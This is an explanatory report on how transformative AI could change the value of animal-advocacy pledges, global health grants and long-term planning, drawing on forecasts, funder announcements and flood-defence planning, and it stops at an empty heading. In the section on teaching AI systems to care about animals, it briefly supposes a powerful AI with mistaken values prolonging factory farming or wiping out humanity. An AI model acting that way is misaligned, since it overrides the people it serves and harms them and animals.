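Some uncertainty about pledges has nothing to do with AI. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare* (2023) cites an earlier estimate by Šimčikas that companies keep between 48% and 84% of their cage-free commitments. Using the top of that range instead of the bottom makes a pledge 1.75 times as valuable, while using Šimčikas's discount rates instead of the 10% discount makes it 2.5 times as valuable. Advocates can reduce their uncertainty about whether companies keep pledges by checking what companies have done,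 but they have no comparable record for choosing a discount rate.

### Bollard's six outcomes for 2050

Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making for farm animals, asked why the memo valued effects after AGI at about zero. He described six outcomes for 2050, and another commenter then gave rough probabilities for them.

| Outcome in 2050 | Could the pledge still matter? | The other commenter's probability |
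|---|---|---|
| No physical humans remain, because they have died out or become digital minds | No | 65% |
| People remain, but a new kind of food has replaced eggs from hens | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but have abandoned McDonald's, because they have become either much richer or too poor | No | Low |
| The world changes radically, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AGI turns out to matter about as much as the internet | Yes | Almost zero |
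| Nobody builds AGI | Yes | 15% |

Bollard gave no probabilities, but he didn't think the first three outcomes were obviously more likely than the last three. If the two groups are equally likely, a pledge has a 50% chance of still mattering in 2050, equivalent to a discount of 2.7% a year from 2025. The other commenter's figures leave a 15% to 20% chance, or a discount of 6% to 7% a year. A flat discount of 10% a year leaves only a 7% chance, so it is harsher than the view of someone who gave human extinction a 50% chance.

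West answered that even futures that sound fairly normal are probably stranger than people imagine. He said companies already treat a rise of about 40% in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon their pledges, so a complete change in the economy would be an even better one. He also thought that if McDonald's could run without human staff, someone would soon find a more profitable method than keeping hens in cages. That method might be crueller, and a pledge about cages would not prevent it.

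West said he did not strongly believe these particular predictions. He was defending the claim that advocates should not assume a pledge will keep its full value, which is weaker than the memo's claim. He agreed that pledges should not lose much value if AGI resembled the internet. He also warned that a world without AGI might be one that had suffered a nuclear war, which would be bad for cage-free campaigns too.

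The memo's rule applies only after a transformation, so it gives no reason to write off the pledge in either of the last two outcomes. Besides the likelihood of each outcome, Bollard and West disagree mainly about the fourth, in which the world changes radically but people still buy cheap breakfasts from McDonald's. Dickens says transformative AI and factory farming could not plausibly coexist. A commenter on the memo replied that most of the same people would still be alive ten years after the change, with much the same tastes, because a culture's values shift mainly as younger generations replace older ones. If AI extended human lives, old tastes might last even longer.

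Even in the fourth outcome, a pledge might achieve little. Another commenter argued that if AI made people much richer, they would hardly notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, so farms might stop caging hens without any campaign. Bollard had already doubted this kind of argument in *What could AI mean for animals?* (2023). He wrote that the world is rich enough to end factory farming many times over, and "we just choose not to". Šimčikas adds that rich countries have probably made no progress for ducks, sheep and other farmed species that have no advocates of their own.

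Technology might eliminate the farms instead. Vaintrob and West expect some invention to replace farm animals, just as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. Bollard is less confident. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, that chickens are "unbeatable" at turning grain into protein. AI would have to beat a production method that people have spent decades making cheaper, although that might be possible with technology far beyond today's.

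### Decisions that could outlast the change

Vaintrob and West make an exception for effects that someone can give a definite reason to expect in the transformed era. They look for "pockets of predictability", features of the world that remain foreseeable when most do not. A related exception is lock-in, when a decision becomes so hard to reverse that it shapes what happens long afterwards.

Their main example is a law that tells the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, which helps keep animal farming profitable even when demand is low. If a government extended such a rule and used AI to enforce it, farms might go on raising animals that nobody wanted to eat. An international agreement that protected "historical practices" could have a similar effect. Vaintrob and West think that parts of US law are unusually likely to survive a transformation. A law can also stay in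 force after people lose enthusiasm for it, and farm lobbies would defend this one, whereas a company can drop a pledge whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

They found no specific law or treaty that advocates should campaign against now. They recommended searching for such opportunities but thought it too early to spend much money on them. Many laws of this kind would also be worth opposing in a normal future. Campaigning against a permanent subsidy for unwanted meat, for example, would do some good if AI progress stalled and might do far more if it continued.

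Vaintrob and West expect farming to fade, so they suggest that work aimed at the transformed era should concentrate on wild animals. If nobody needs animals for food or labour, the remaining ones will mostly be those that people keep for sentimental reasons or preserve in nature. Someone who agrees with Bollard about chickens has less reason to concentrate on wild animals.

In *What success looks like for animals* (2026), Masterson aims for broader change, arguing that moral and economic shifts determine which specific reforms are possible. One such shift is the expansion of the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Unlike a promise about cages, a general concern for animals would apply to farming methods that nobody has invented yet. But it is harder to measure, and Vaintrob and West would ask why we should expect it to survive the transformation by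 AI.

### Teaching AI systems to care about animals

If AI systems will make many important decisions, advocates could try to influence the systems' values. In 2023 Bollard suggested that AI companies commit to the well-being of all sentient beings, train their models to prefer answers that harm animals less, and refuse to work for factory farms. He thought some leaders of AI companies might be sympathetic.

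Such changes would have to last through many generations of models. Vaintrob and West give two reasons why they might. Companies may keep copying the documents that set out how a model should behave, and they use today's models to produce training data for later ones. But a company could adopt a new training method, or remove a value that annoyed its customers, such as one that made a model refuse to explain how to cook veal.

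Values may also matter less than competition. A farmer who loves animals still struggles to run a cruelty-free farm, because rivals who use crueller methods can charge less. AI systems competing for resources could face similar pressure, and those that gave up some efficiency for animals' sake might lose to those that did not. Vaintrob and West worry that advocates have focused too much on a simple scenario in which a single AI's values decide everything.

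Their most surprising argument is that successful advocacy could prolong farming. If advocates gave a powerful AI strong but slightly mistaken beliefs about how people should treat farm animals, it might keep farms going in some improved form when they would otherwise have disappeared as unprofitable. A reader asked whether they meant an AI that had to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and therefore prevented the end of farming, since it needed farms to pursue its goal.

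West replied by citing the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. If that right became permanent, it could prevent scientists from altering farm animals to feel less pain, even though it sounds friendly to animals. Another commenter objected that an AI capable of misreading its values so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. That objection is weaker against West's example, because the AI would be following the rule correctly and the people who wrote it would have made the mistake.

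Vaintrob and West still think that more concern for animals in future AI systems would probably be good. They prefer general values, such as care in moral reasoning, to specific rules about hens. They would leave the work to people well placed to do it, and would not move money from other promising projects. The argument also weakens the case for making any detailed reform permanent, even one that most advocates would welcome today.

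### Capacity for later

Advocates who don't know what will help in a transformed world can still build capacity that might be useful in many possible futures. They could learn to use AI tools well, make contacts at AI companies and in governments, or keep some money in reserve. A commenter on the memo thought that animal advocates who expected AGI within ten years should generally invest their money now and give it away later, when they would know more. They would be betting that money will still have influence after the change, and that someone will still be able to spend it well.

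A movement also risks preparing indefinitely and never acting. By one participant's count in January 2026, more than 300 people had attended the largest conference on AI and animals, and more than 300 had completed a fellowship, but at most about a dozen spent any part of a full-time job on reducing the harm that transformative AI could do to animals. Nearly all of them were organising or planning. The participant also listed projects that one or two people could carry out within a few years, but concluded that the case for even the most appealing ones depended on judgements made with little information.

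Interest in how AI will affect animals has grown much faster than agreement about it. The EA Forum's *AI x Animals* page lists more than sixty posts from the first nine months of 2026, many of them announcements of courses and events. Several came from a debate week on AGI and animals in March. In June Hazo published *AI Probably Won't Make Factory Farms Obsolete*, which contradicts both Dickens and the memo's central expectation about farming.

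Donors' behaviour may change sooner than farms do. In *The AI Windfall* (2026), Bollard reports that people who had recently made millions from AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals, and many planned to give much more. Vaintrob and West had recommended raising money from donors who had invested in AI. A commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* (2025) argued that if donors will be far richer in a few years, they may be able to buy later improvements cheaply, so advocates today should concentrate on benefits that arrive before then. The new donations support this argument.

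### Projects that pay off quickly

The memo's firmest advice concerns the normal era. Advocates should prefer projects that help animals soon, and Vaintrob and West suggest that ignoring everything more than ten years away might be a workable, if very crude, rule. Electrical stunners for shrimp fit this rule well. A commenter calculated that a stunner begins to help about 1.6 years after a donation, and assumed that it then helps for ten years. On those figures, a cut-off ten years after the donation leaves 84% of the value, and a cut-off at five years leaves 34%.

 

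New cage-free pledges fit the rule badly. Campaigners used to ask companies for pledges that would take effect almost a decade later, then used those pledges to argue for state laws that bound every producer. *Input needed AI animal advocacy* praises this patience but concludes that "This kind of strategy is not viable in 2026." At a discount of 10% a year, a pledge that takes effect in nine years keeps 39% of its value, so the conclusion is too strong unless the transformation is very close or other projects are nearly as good.

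AI could also change the campaigns before it transforms anything else. *How Could AI Affect Different Animal Advocacy Interventions?* suggests that charities might use AI to check farm footage and supply records for broken pledges. Companies might respond that sensors now let them care for each hen so well that they don't need to remove the cages. Either could change the share of pledges that companies keep (48% to 84%), and advocates could observe the change within a few years.

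Anima International, which had asked for the memo, reports that its cage-free programme remained its most important one in 2025. Heavy discounting does not clearly count against that choice, because most of the programme's current work in Poland is getting companies to keep old promises. Lidl Poland, which made its promise in 2016, says it now sells only cage-free eggs. A new pledge is so vulnerable to AI because of the long wait before it takes effect. That wait is over for promises that have come due, and hens benefit as soon as a company keeps one.

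## Global health: forecasts and scenarios for one field

The clinic funder originally wanted to know how many people malaria would kill in 2040 if AI advanced rapidly by 2030, and how many if it didn't. The nearest published answer comes from LEAP's tenth survey, which the panel completed between 16 June and 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's forecasts of deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction.

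### Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria

These three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, a fall of 34%, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly, a fall of 80%. Superforecasters and the public also expect fewer deaths under rapid progress than under slow progress, but by a smaller margin.

The funder's plan ends in 2041. If deaths fell by the same percentage every year, the three diseases would kill about 1.9 million people that year in the slow case and 860,000 in the rapid one. If malaria still caused about a quarter of those deaths, it would kill about 450,000 people in the slow case and 200,000 in the rapid one. The gap between the two cases in 2041 would probably be smaller than this, because new treatments take years to reach patients and more of the rapid case's improvement would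 come later. Her clinics would still have malaria patients in both cases.

She can get a rough unconditional forecast by weighting the cases by the AI experts' probabilities in Karger's growth survey. The three diseases would kill about 1.5 million people in 2050 if moderate progress helps no more than slow progress, and about 0.9 million if it helps as much as rapid progress.

LEAP's own figures for the pace of AI are less suitable as weights, because they predict how the panel will vote. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how far such a prediction can differ from a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 20% would wrongly report it if it didn't. Her best answer to LEAP's question is then about 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).

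A commenter on that essay raised a different objection, that LEAP's "slow" scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. The commenter thought even this had less than one chance in a thousand. Few forecasters are so sceptical, but because the scenario assumes this progress, the figure of 1.65 million deaths is not a forecast for a world in which AI stalls.

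Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about these diseases in the near term, because so many of the deaths result from poverty and inadequate health systems. Suppose a drug cures 80% of the people who take it, but only 40% of patients get it. It then saves 32% of patients. A perfect drug that reached the same share of patients would save 40%, while getting the original drug to twice as many would save 64%. Other forecasters replied that AI might reduce poverty, which would lower deaths even where medicine had not improved.

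Because of the same constraint, Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* recommends that funders who buy AI tools for poorer countries also pay for the infrastructure and staff that make the tools usable.

Health systems also depend on foreign budgets, which can change much faster than either medicine or AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), commissioned by GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, reports forecasts made in March 2025 of US funding for global health. Superforecasters estimated that funding in the 2026 fiscal year would be 65% of its 2024 level, with an 80% chance that it would be between 22% and 91%. They weighed the government's cancellation of most of its aid programmes against Congress's habit of restoring money that presidents try to cut. Even over so short a period, a planner who relied on American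 money had to allow for losing as little as about a tenth of it or more than three quarters.

### Longer and richer lives

LEAP also asked about life expectancy in the United States, meaning how long a newborn would live on average if death rates stayed as they were in the year of its birth. It was 79 years in 2023. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

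Life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. For the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the slow forecast implies less than half that gain, and the rapid forecast only about a quarter more than it. The rapid forecast is cautious for a scenario in which, according to *Introducing LEAP*, AI independently develops new cures for cancer by 2030. Many forecasters expected richer Americans to gain more than poorer ones. More optimistic panellists thought AI would tackle the main causes of death in ways available to everyone, and some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer.

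Forecasters expect rapid AI progress to raise growth more in rich economies than in poor ones. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% a year over the past two decades, and emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. If growth stayed at 6% and 5%, a country with a tenth of a rich country's output would take about 240 years to catch up, compared with about 100 years at the recent rates of 4.4% and 2%.

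The poorer country would still be better off than if its growth had stayed at 4.4%, because its output would double every 12 years instead of every 16. Some forecasters feared it would do worse, because AI and robots could bring factories back to rich countries and keep workers elsewhere from moving into more productive jobs. Others expected a boom, and the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that developing economies would grow by at least 11% in 2050, and the same chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10%.

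Even so, forecasters did not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between about 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI progressed, and no median in any scenario exceeded 6.1. Forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had changed the average much. Some also expected the gains to go to a minority, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

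People can value a technology highly without rating their lives any better. Experts and superforecasters both expected American chatbot users to want, on average, about $450 to give up AI for one month in 2026. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the figure to reach $1,500 by 2030. The two scenarios differ by more than a million deaths a year but hardly differ in life satisfaction, so a health funder's choice of measure matters as much as the pace of AI.

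### Coefficient Giving's four possibilities

Global health donors have usually assumed that the future will be fairly continuous with the past, as Deena Mousa of Coefficient Giving acknowledged when announcing a new round of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, open until 21 August 2026, offered $10–30 million for work on global health and prosperity in a world that AI has transformed. The round excluded catastrophes, which another of its funds covers, and projects that merely use AI as a tool. Applicants did not have to predict which future would occur. The call described four possibilities, which could overlap:

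| What AI does | What would then hold back improvements for the poor | An example of a useful grant |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses decades of biomedical progress into a few years | Regulatory approval and distribution | An organisation that plans how poor countries will get AI-discovered treatments |
| Speeds up drug design far more than the later stages | Laboratory work, trials, regulatory review and manufacturing | Capacity for clinical trials in poorer countries |
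| Causes explosive economic growth | Political support for aid and ways of distributing it | Design work for an institution that would share AI's benefits |
| Removes a step on the usual path out of poverty | Lost jobs and falling tax revenue | Research on tax systems that depend less on wages |

The fourth possibility could harm health even without a new disease. Many countries have grown richer by moving workers from farms to factories and then to services such as call centres. If AI takes over call-centre work and manufacturing returns to rich countries, the large young populations of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa may not find work. A government that raises 30% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose a tenth of its revenue if total wages fell by a third, while more people needed help.

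LEAP's forecasts do not show which of these possibilities to prepare for. Deaths from the three diseases could fall by 80% because AI quickly found cures that health systems took twenty years to deliver, or because AI helped poor countries grow and build better health systems that used existing medicines. A new vaccine plant would be much more useful in the first case than in the second.

Forecasts about particular treatments are more informative. Coefficient Giving commissioned some from 15 of the most accurate forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *Frontiers in Disease Prevention* (2026) reports that they expect M72, a tuberculosis vaccine now in its final large trial, to be licensed in February 2032. It would be the first new tuberculosis vaccine in over a century. Their median forecast is that 168 million people will have completed vaccination by 2040, but they see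 a 34% chance that fewer than 200,000 will.

Much of that risk arises after the scientific work. M72 contains an ingredient that the drug company GSK also uses in a shingles vaccine with sales of about $4 billion a year. GSK has declined to spend the roughly $200 million needed to scale up production for tuberculosis. Past vaccines have taken a median of 5.4 years from first licence to first introduction through Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. Adults would also have to return for a second dose, and in sub-Saharan Africa only about a fifth of people complete the two-dose course of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer.

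Politics may delay a way of fighting malaria in the same way. Scientists can engineer mosquitoes with a "gene drive", which spreads a chosen trait through a wild population and could make the mosquitoes die out or stop carrying malaria. The forecasters think the technology is essentially ready, yet their median date for a first release is April 2036. An official who approves a release risks her career if it goes wrong and gains little if it succeeds. In 2025, police in Burkina Faso raided the local partner of a leading research programme, which then stopped work there.

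These forecasts support the second possibility, because designing vaccines faster would do nothing about GSK's ingredient or the official's career. But the forecasts concern existing treatments. If AI designed a single-dose tuberculosis vaccine without a proprietary ingredient, health systems could avoid some of these obstacles.

### Spending sooner

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. On 23 July 2026, it raised this to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason is that the organisation expects its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and others to give far more in future and compete for the same cheap ways of saving lives.

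Suppose $100 buys an extra year of healthy life today. If a funder invests the $100 at 5% for ten years, she will have about $163. By then, other donors may have paid for the cheapest programmes, so that a healthy year costs $300. Her money would then buy just over half a year, and she would have done more good by spending the $100 at once. Waiting would be better only if the price stayed below $163.

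Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so money spent now prepares them for larger sums later. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and has invited people to set up new funds that could use the money it expects. As part of the expansion, it has raised its cost limit for health programmes from about $50 to $100 per year of healthy life. It warns that the expected donations depend on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

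AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects transformative AI, if managed safely, to make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. A fixed sum for global health would then do more good before the change than after it. This argument doesn't require knowing the date, and Coefficient Giving's staff disagree about when the change will come. A higher probability of transformation, or an earlier expected date, is a reason to spend somewhat faster.

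An AI boom could also be a reason to wait. If the $100 were invested in shares that grew tenfold while the price of a healthy year tripled, it would buy more than three healthy years instead of one. The argument for spending soon is therefore strongest for donors whose money would not grow with AI, and for diseases that AI is likely to make rare.

### Would early AI make other causes pointless?

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have debated the more drastic view that an imminent transformation makes work on anything except AI nearly useless. Its supporters argue that a well-behaved superintelligence would solve problems such as malaria better than people can, and that a hostile one would leave nobody to help. They add that even if neither happened, the world would change so much that today's plans would fail, so donors should save their money until they can see what is needed.

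Defenders of other causes answer that many problems need more than intelligence. For example, HIV drugs already work, but patients lose them when governments stop paying. These defenders suggest asking how many separate things a project needs, such as an invention, funding, a change in the law or new habits, and whether AI would also help the project's opponents. Malaria is a relatively easy case because no industry defends it, whereas meat companies would use AI to protect factory farming.

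They also point out that a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that saving lives will have mattered as usual. Donors who wait risk losing the experienced people they will need later. If the future is too uncertain to justify work on malaria, it may also be too uncertain to justify much of the work on AI.

People have also exaggerated such transformations before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation collapsed or a single government ruling the world. None of these occurred, and diplomacy and conventional weapons remained important after the atomic bomb. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how an intelligent person can overlook less extreme outcomes.

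Critics of the defence think it refutes a claim few people need to make. A donor can believe that bed nets will remain valuable and still give to AI safety because she thinks it does more good. Another critic proposed the weaker claim that transformative AI removes 50–90% of the value of other work. A project three times as good as its best rival would still be 1.5 times as good as that rival after losing half its value, but only 0.3 times as good after losing 90%.

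Defenders objected to any flat percentage because AI could make some projects more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients of biological weapons matters more once people can learn from AI how to use them. The critic who raised the comparison with AI safety doubted that such cases were common. Another critic feared that people would use this reasoning to justify small changes to what they already did. The defenders accepted that risk but still thought each project needed its own assessment, which for a health funder means comparing the grants she could make.

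### Three grants under slow and rapid progress

Bed nets are the easiest case. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* reports that the grant paid for 92 million nets, at about $3 each, in one country with a heavy malaria burden. GiveWell believed that half of them would otherwise have gone unfunded. Nets delivered in 2027 will wear out around 2030, the year by which LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios diverge, so the funder can buy them without knowing which scenario will happen and decide about the next set when they wear out. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, writes that AGI timelines don't matter to the daily work of distributing them.

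*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* suggests that an early transformation might justify much cheaper bed nets that last only a year. The advantage is small unless the transformation is very close. If nets have a 10% chance of becoming unnecessary after each year, a three-year net still gives 2.71 useful years on average (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). A one-year net would then be the better buy if it cost less than 37% as much as a three-year net, including delivery, compared with less than 33% if nets were certain to stay useful.

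Clinical-trial capacity is more useful if AI progresses rapidly, because researchers would have many more treatments to test, but it is also useful if AI progresses slowly. For example, researchers will analyse the results of the trial of MTBVAC, another tuberculosis vaccine, after about 35 people have fallen ill. With so few cases, the trial can give a clear answer only if the vaccine prevents at least half of infections from becoming disease, and Metaculus's forecasters expect it to prevent about 35%. The trial may therefore be inconclusive even if the vaccine works, and a larger one could show whether it does.

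Trials are not always the bottleneck. The M72 trial recruited 20,000 people in five countries ahead of schedule, while the supply of an ingredient in M72 remained unresolved. New trial sites will probably take years to train staff and win regulators' trust, so the funder may have to pay for them before she knows how fast AI is progressing.

Transformative AI could most reduce the value of programmes that raise incomes over decades. Charities that treat children for parasitic worms, for example, justify much of their cost by what those children may later earn as a result. A child treated at age eight in 2026 might work from 2036 to 2076, so only five of her 40 working years would come before 2041. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, raising GiveWell's discount rate to 7% to allow for transformative AI and other upheavals would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of these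 charities by 45–46%.

*Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* also recommends being less enthusiastic about deworming, since rapid growth might make people rich anyway and nobody can predict deworming's benefits in such a world. A commenter replied that growth would have to reach poor people quickly, which did not always happen in earlier technological revolutions. LEAP's forecast of 6% growth in developing countries supports the commenter. After 25 years at 6%, output would be about 4.3 times as large, compared with 2.9 times at 4.4%. If incomes grew at the same rates, an extra $100 a year would still matter to a worker in the faster-growing economy, though about a third less than in the slower one.

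The table below gives invented figures for how much good each grant does per dollar, with bed nets set at 1. It treats moderate AI progress the same as slow progress.

| Grant | Slow or moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical-trial capacity | 0.8 | 3 |
| Deworming | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With these figures, deworming is the best choice if AI progresses slowly, and trial capacity is the best if it progresses rapidly. The funder should switch from deworming to trial capacity when the chance of rapid progress passes about 14%. In Karger's survey, the superforecasters' average was 12.6% and the AI experts' was 16.1%, so she would choose deworming if she followed the superforecasters and tr capacity if she followed the AI experts. But if she followed the wrong group, she would do only about 3–6% less good than she could have, because the two grants are almost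 equally good near the switching point.

Her estimate of what the trials would achieve matters more. If rapid progress made trial capacity twice as good as bed nets rather than three times as good, the switching point would rise to 21%, and deworming would be the better choice whichever group's probability she used. To choose between the two estimates, she would need to know how many promising treatments are waiting for trials and what happens to treatments after their trials. People who have run trials in poorer countries can probably judge this better than AI forecasters.

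## Planning when forecasts disagree, and what to ask of superforecasters

The funder's choice between deworming and trial capacity depends on the chance of rapid AI progress. Forecasters disagree about that chance, and she has to spend the money before anyone knows who was right. Flood engineers and water managers have worked with similar disagreements for decades. They call it deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model for calculating them.

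### Starting from the plan

In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to the Falkland Islands, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued about computer models of combat. Critics challenged the modellers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the modellers had about two months to work while the fleet sailed. They declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. The critics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

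RAND researchers later developed a different use for such models, called robust decision making. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that relying on prediction can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and that robust decision making leads to better decisions without better predictions. Analysts simulate a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. In a study of the Colorado River, RAND simulated water-management strategies under about 24,000 possible futures and compared the strategies on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation.

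A small charity can use a simpler method that RAND devised to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on, then pick out those that could prove false during its lifetime. For the clinics, one such assumption is that patients will still need to travel for a diagnosis in 2038. The funder could make the clinics useful even to people who diagnose themselves at home, for example by adding a vaccination service. She could also limit her losses by renting some buildings instead of constructing them. Finally, she could choose a signpost, which is an event or measure, named in advance, that would signal a need to change course, such as the licensing of home diagnostic software.

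Scenario planning is older and needs no computer. Planners write a few contrasting stories about the future, usually without probabilities, and look for a plan that works acceptably in all of them. People who disagree about AI can each start from the story they find most likely and then consider the others. But the stories may leave out what actually happens, and without probabilities a planner may spend as much preparing for a remote possibility as for a likely one.

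### Choosing between two plans

Suppose a long-lived plan yields 100 units of benefit if change is slow and 30 if it is rapid. A plan with faster results yields 60 and 50, respectively. If the probability of rapid change is *p*, the long-lived plan's expected benefit is 100 − 70*p* and the faster plan's is 60 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is two thirds.

| Chance of rapid change | Long-lived plan | Quick-payoff plan |
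|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86 | 58 |
| 40% | 72 | 56 |
| 60% | 58 | 54 |
| 80% | 44 | 52 |

Forecasters who give rapid change a 20% chance should choose the same plan as those who give it 60%. As with the clinics and the bed nets, the choice depends on which side of the switching point the probability falls. Every group's average in Karger's survey was below 20% for rapid progress by 2030, so the long-lived plan would stay ahead even if the true probability were three times as high. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could reasonably put the chance over the plan's whole life above two thirds, which would favor switching plans.

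A planner who trusts none of these probabilities can compare regrets instead. Regret is the difference between what a plan yields and what the best plan would have yielded in the same world. The long-lived plan has no regret if change is slow and a regret of 20 if it is rapid (50 − 30). The quick plan has a regret of 40 if change is slow (100 − 60) and none if it is rapid. The long-lived plan therefore has the smaller maximum regret, but the quick plan has the better worst case, yielding at least 50 rather than 30. A planner can avoid stating a probability this way, but she still has to decide whether limiting her regret matters more to her than improving her worst outcome.

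She could also split her money between the two plans. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, putting two thirds into the long-lived plan and one third into the quick one gives a regret of about 13 in either world, which is lower than the maximum regret from either plan alone.

These calculations are sensitive to which worlds the planner includes. Suppose the planner has left out a world in which foreign aid collapses, where the long-lived plan yields nothing and the quick one yields 40. If that world has a 20% chance, the quick plan becomes the better choice once rapid change is more than 40% likely, down from 67%. Both plans now have a maximum regret of 40, so minimising maximum regret no longer favours either.

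The payoffs may also be guesses. If the long-lived plan is worth 0 under rapid change, the switching point falls to 44%. If it is worth 45, the switching point rises to 89%, and if it is worth more than 50, the long-lived plan is better at any probability of rapid change. A planner who doesn't know whether her clinics would be worth 0 or 45 in a transformed world gains little from a more precise forecast of when the transformation will happen.

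The regret rule has a stranger defect, which is that an option it rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a reckless third plan that yields 90 if change is rapid and nothing if it is slow. The long-lived plan's maximum regret rises to 60, while the quick plan's remains 40, so the rule now selects the quick plan, although neither plan has changed. The rule rejects the reckless plan, whose maximum regret is 100. A planner should therefore check whether her answer depends on an option she would never choose.

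### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, has protected London from North Sea storm surges since the 1980s. It protects the city less well as the sea rises, and upgrading or replacing it could cost billions of pounds. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a six-year project to plan the estuary's defences up to 2100. In the central scenario, extreme water levels would rise 90 centimetres by then. The worst case was initially 4.2 metres, which further research lowered to 2.7. Building for the central scenario might leave London exposed, but building for the worst case could waste a great deal of money.

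The planners looked for the water levels at which existing defences would stop being adequate. They then set out four packages of measures, ranging from improvements to the present barrier to a new barrage across the estuary. The packages did not differ until the water had risen by more than 50 centimetres, and even then London could switch between them cheaply. The agency could therefore start by maintaining and raising existing defences, and choose among the expensive options later. Using the worst-case scenario changed the ranking of the long-term options but not what the agency should do first.

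For each large measure, the planners worked backwards from the date when London would need it. If a new barrier must operate by 2070 and takes thirty years to plan and build, the Environment Agency has to choose it by 2040. Faster sea-level rise would bring both dates forward. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that staff review indicators, such as the condition of defences and the number of homes, every five years and update the plan every ten.

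The first ten-year review changed the timetable. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reported that the sea was rising faster than before and could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher scenario. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's future moved from 2050 to 2040. Two options had originally looked best, but the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept them all open.

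The sea was part of the reason, but the agency also wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. It raised its estimate of the time needed to plan downstream upgrades from five years to between ten and fifteen. A planner who watches AI closely could likewise underestimate how long her own organisation would take to respond.

*Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, a British evidence review, calls such pathways the most effective tool available for dealing with uncertainty and the Thames plan a world-leading example. Kingsborough (2016), in an Oxford thesis, thought planners had not fully explored how monitoring and evaluation could improve decisions on the Thames. Monitoring has continued, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a 15-year review added in August 2026. But nobody can yet tell whether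 the plan will cost London less than a fixed one would have, because the largest decision is still years away.

Elsewhere, the method has been hard to carry out. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) reviewed 238 papers and found that few governments had fully implemented their pathways. They blamed rigid planning rules, short political cycles, developers who wanted quick profits, and officials reluctant to create uncertainty for those developers. Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor, and only 13 set values that would trigger action. The review's contributors include people who developed the method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

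Planners who delay decisions to stay flexible also risk losing the money to carry them out. Haasnoot and colleagues describe a flood plan for New Zealand's Hutt River in which officials could have spread decisions over time. Residents asked for land along the river to be cleared soon, because the money was available and might not be later. A charity whose main donor may lose interest in five years has the same reason to act before it has all the evidence.

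### Signposts that come early enough

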